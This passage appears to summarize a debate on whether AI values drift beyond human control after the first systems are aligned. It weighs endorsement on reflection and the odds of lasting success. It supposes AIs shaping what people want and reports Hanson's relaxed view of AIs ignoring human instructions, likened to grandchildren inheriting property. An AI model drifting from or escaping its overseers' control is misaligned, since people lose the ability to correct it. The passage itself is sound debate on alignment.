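Even if people aligned the first powerful AIs, the values of later ones could drift. Mowshowitz summarized Hanson's view as "alignment is easy in the short run and impossible in the long run", and Hanson agreed with the summary. The first AIs will help design the next ones, and each new version may change a little. An AI that tries to give people what they want may also influence what they want by talking to them all day.

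Everyone involved could approve of each step. On the earlier line, where today's values are at 50, suppose that people at any point would endorse, on reflection, a move of up to 10 points. Ten moves of 10 points, each endorsed at the time, would take values to 150, though people today would endorse nothing beyond 60. Endorsement on reflection is therefore a safer test when it includes earlier generations as well as the one just before the change.

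One reply is that later drift in values is no reason to neglect the first step. A ten-year-old should jump out of the way of a car even though she will be a very different person at thirty. A pessimist might answer that humanity is more like a ninety-year-old, with little time left before drift changes everything anyway. But even a ninety-year-old usually wants to jump out of the way, and nobody knows how long values would take to drift that far.

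Aligning the first AIs also affects the chance of succeeding later. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of preventing disastrous drift afterwards if the first AIs are aligned, and no chance if they are not. Raising the chance of aligning them from 50 to 80 per cent raises the chance of lasting success from 15 to 24 per cent. Aligned AIs might also help solve the later problem. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a scenario in which millions of them work on alignment for years, with each improvement making the next one easier.

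Hanson doesn't much mind if people fail to control AIs in the long run. In Lantz's paraphrase, he compared them to grandchildren who inherit property and ignore their grandparents' instructions. Mowshowitz distinguished being sad about what a grandchild did with a fortune from wishing the grandchild had never been born, and asked what would make Hanson wish that people had never built AI. Hanson said he would wish that if he would have preferred humanity to live a while longer and then die out. He found it hard to say which futures would be that bad, but admitted that a vastly uniform one, with nothing complex or interesting in it, would be pretty disappointing.
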